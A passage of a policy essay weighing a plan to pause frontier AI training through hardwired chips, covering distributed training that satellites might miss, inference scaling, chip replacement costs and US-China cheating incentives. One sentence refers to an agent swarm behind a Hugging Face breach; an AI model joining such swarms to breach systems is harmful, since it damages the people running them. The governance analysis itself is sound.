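Developers could spread a training run over many small sites. Satellites would be less likely to detect these sites, and a limit on the size of each cluster might not apply to them. Slow connections between the sites would seriously hamper current training methods, but researchers are working on methods that need less communication. Barnett's plan for restraining AI would restrict this research. The hardwired pause also offers some protection, because the supply of training-capable chips would shrink wherever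 the chips were.

AI could also improve without large training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that rules aimed at pretraining become less effective as companies get better results by letting models reason for longer. This is a particular problem for a plan that would make inference chips widespread, because their owners could give an approved model more time to think or run thousands of copies together. A pause on training wouldn't stop people from running swarms of agents as large as the one behind the Hugging Face breach. Holliday replies that models couldn't improve themselves by training successors on inference-only chips. That blocks the most worrying route, but governments would still have to decide which models were safe enough to approve, using the same imperfect tests as now.

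The economic cost would be large. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone are committing over $700 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for AI infrastructure. Replacing all 20.2 million frontier AI chips would cost about $630 billion at the 2025 price of an H100, roughly $31,000. Replacing them gradually would cost less, since companies already replace old chips regularly, and cheaper inference would offset some of the expense. The larger loss would be whatever better models could have done over ten years. Eichengreen and his co-authors also warn that the companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

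The plan also requires the United States and China to agree. Holliday says the United States could pause alone for a while, but the paper examines only a pause that both countries want. Eichengreen and his co-authors argue that cheating might not be worthwhile, because a country that breaks the agreement loses the benefits of future cooperation. This argument is persuasive for trade deals, where neither side can win outright, but less so if a secret project could produce superintelligence, because a government that expected a permanent advantage would care much less about future cooperation.

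China would also have to accept a pause while it was behind. According to Fithian, the whole country has less AI hardware than OpenAI. China might be more willing to stop after catching up, but the agreement would then be harder to enforce. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.
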